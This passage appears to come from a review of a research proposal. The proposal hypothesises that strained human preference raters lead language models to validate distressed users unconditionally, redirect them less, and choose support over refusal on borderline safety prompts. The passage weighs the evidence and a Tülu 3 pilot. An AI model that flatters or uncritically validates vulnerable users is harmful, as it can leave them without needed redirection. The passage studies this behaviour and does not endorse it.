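| Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to the content | Companies' private records on individual raters |
| Models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral ones | Answers from existing models |
| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Models with known differences in raters or working conditions |
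| Affected models validate distressed users more and redirect them less | The same |
| Affected models respond to borderline safety prompts with support more often than refusal | The same |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence for the hypothesis. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from reports about content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that little is known about people who rank answers. Public preference data usually omit raters' workload, breaks and previous tasks, and do not reliably identify the raters.

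The proposed pilot would collect five answers from Tülu 3 to each of 200 prompts at three stages of its training. This would test whether the measures of emotional style are reliable, but it could not show that strained raters caused any difference, partly because GPT-4o rated the new comparisons in Tülu 3's preference data.

Their advice to look at when changes occur would also help in a study of audiences. Strain should build as raters see more distressing material, whereas an audience effect should appear soon after raters learn that somebody new can see their choices. The two could overlap, because a firm that starts watching its raters more closely may also give them more work. Researchers would therefore need records of raters' hours, their recent tasks, and the date the monitoring changed.
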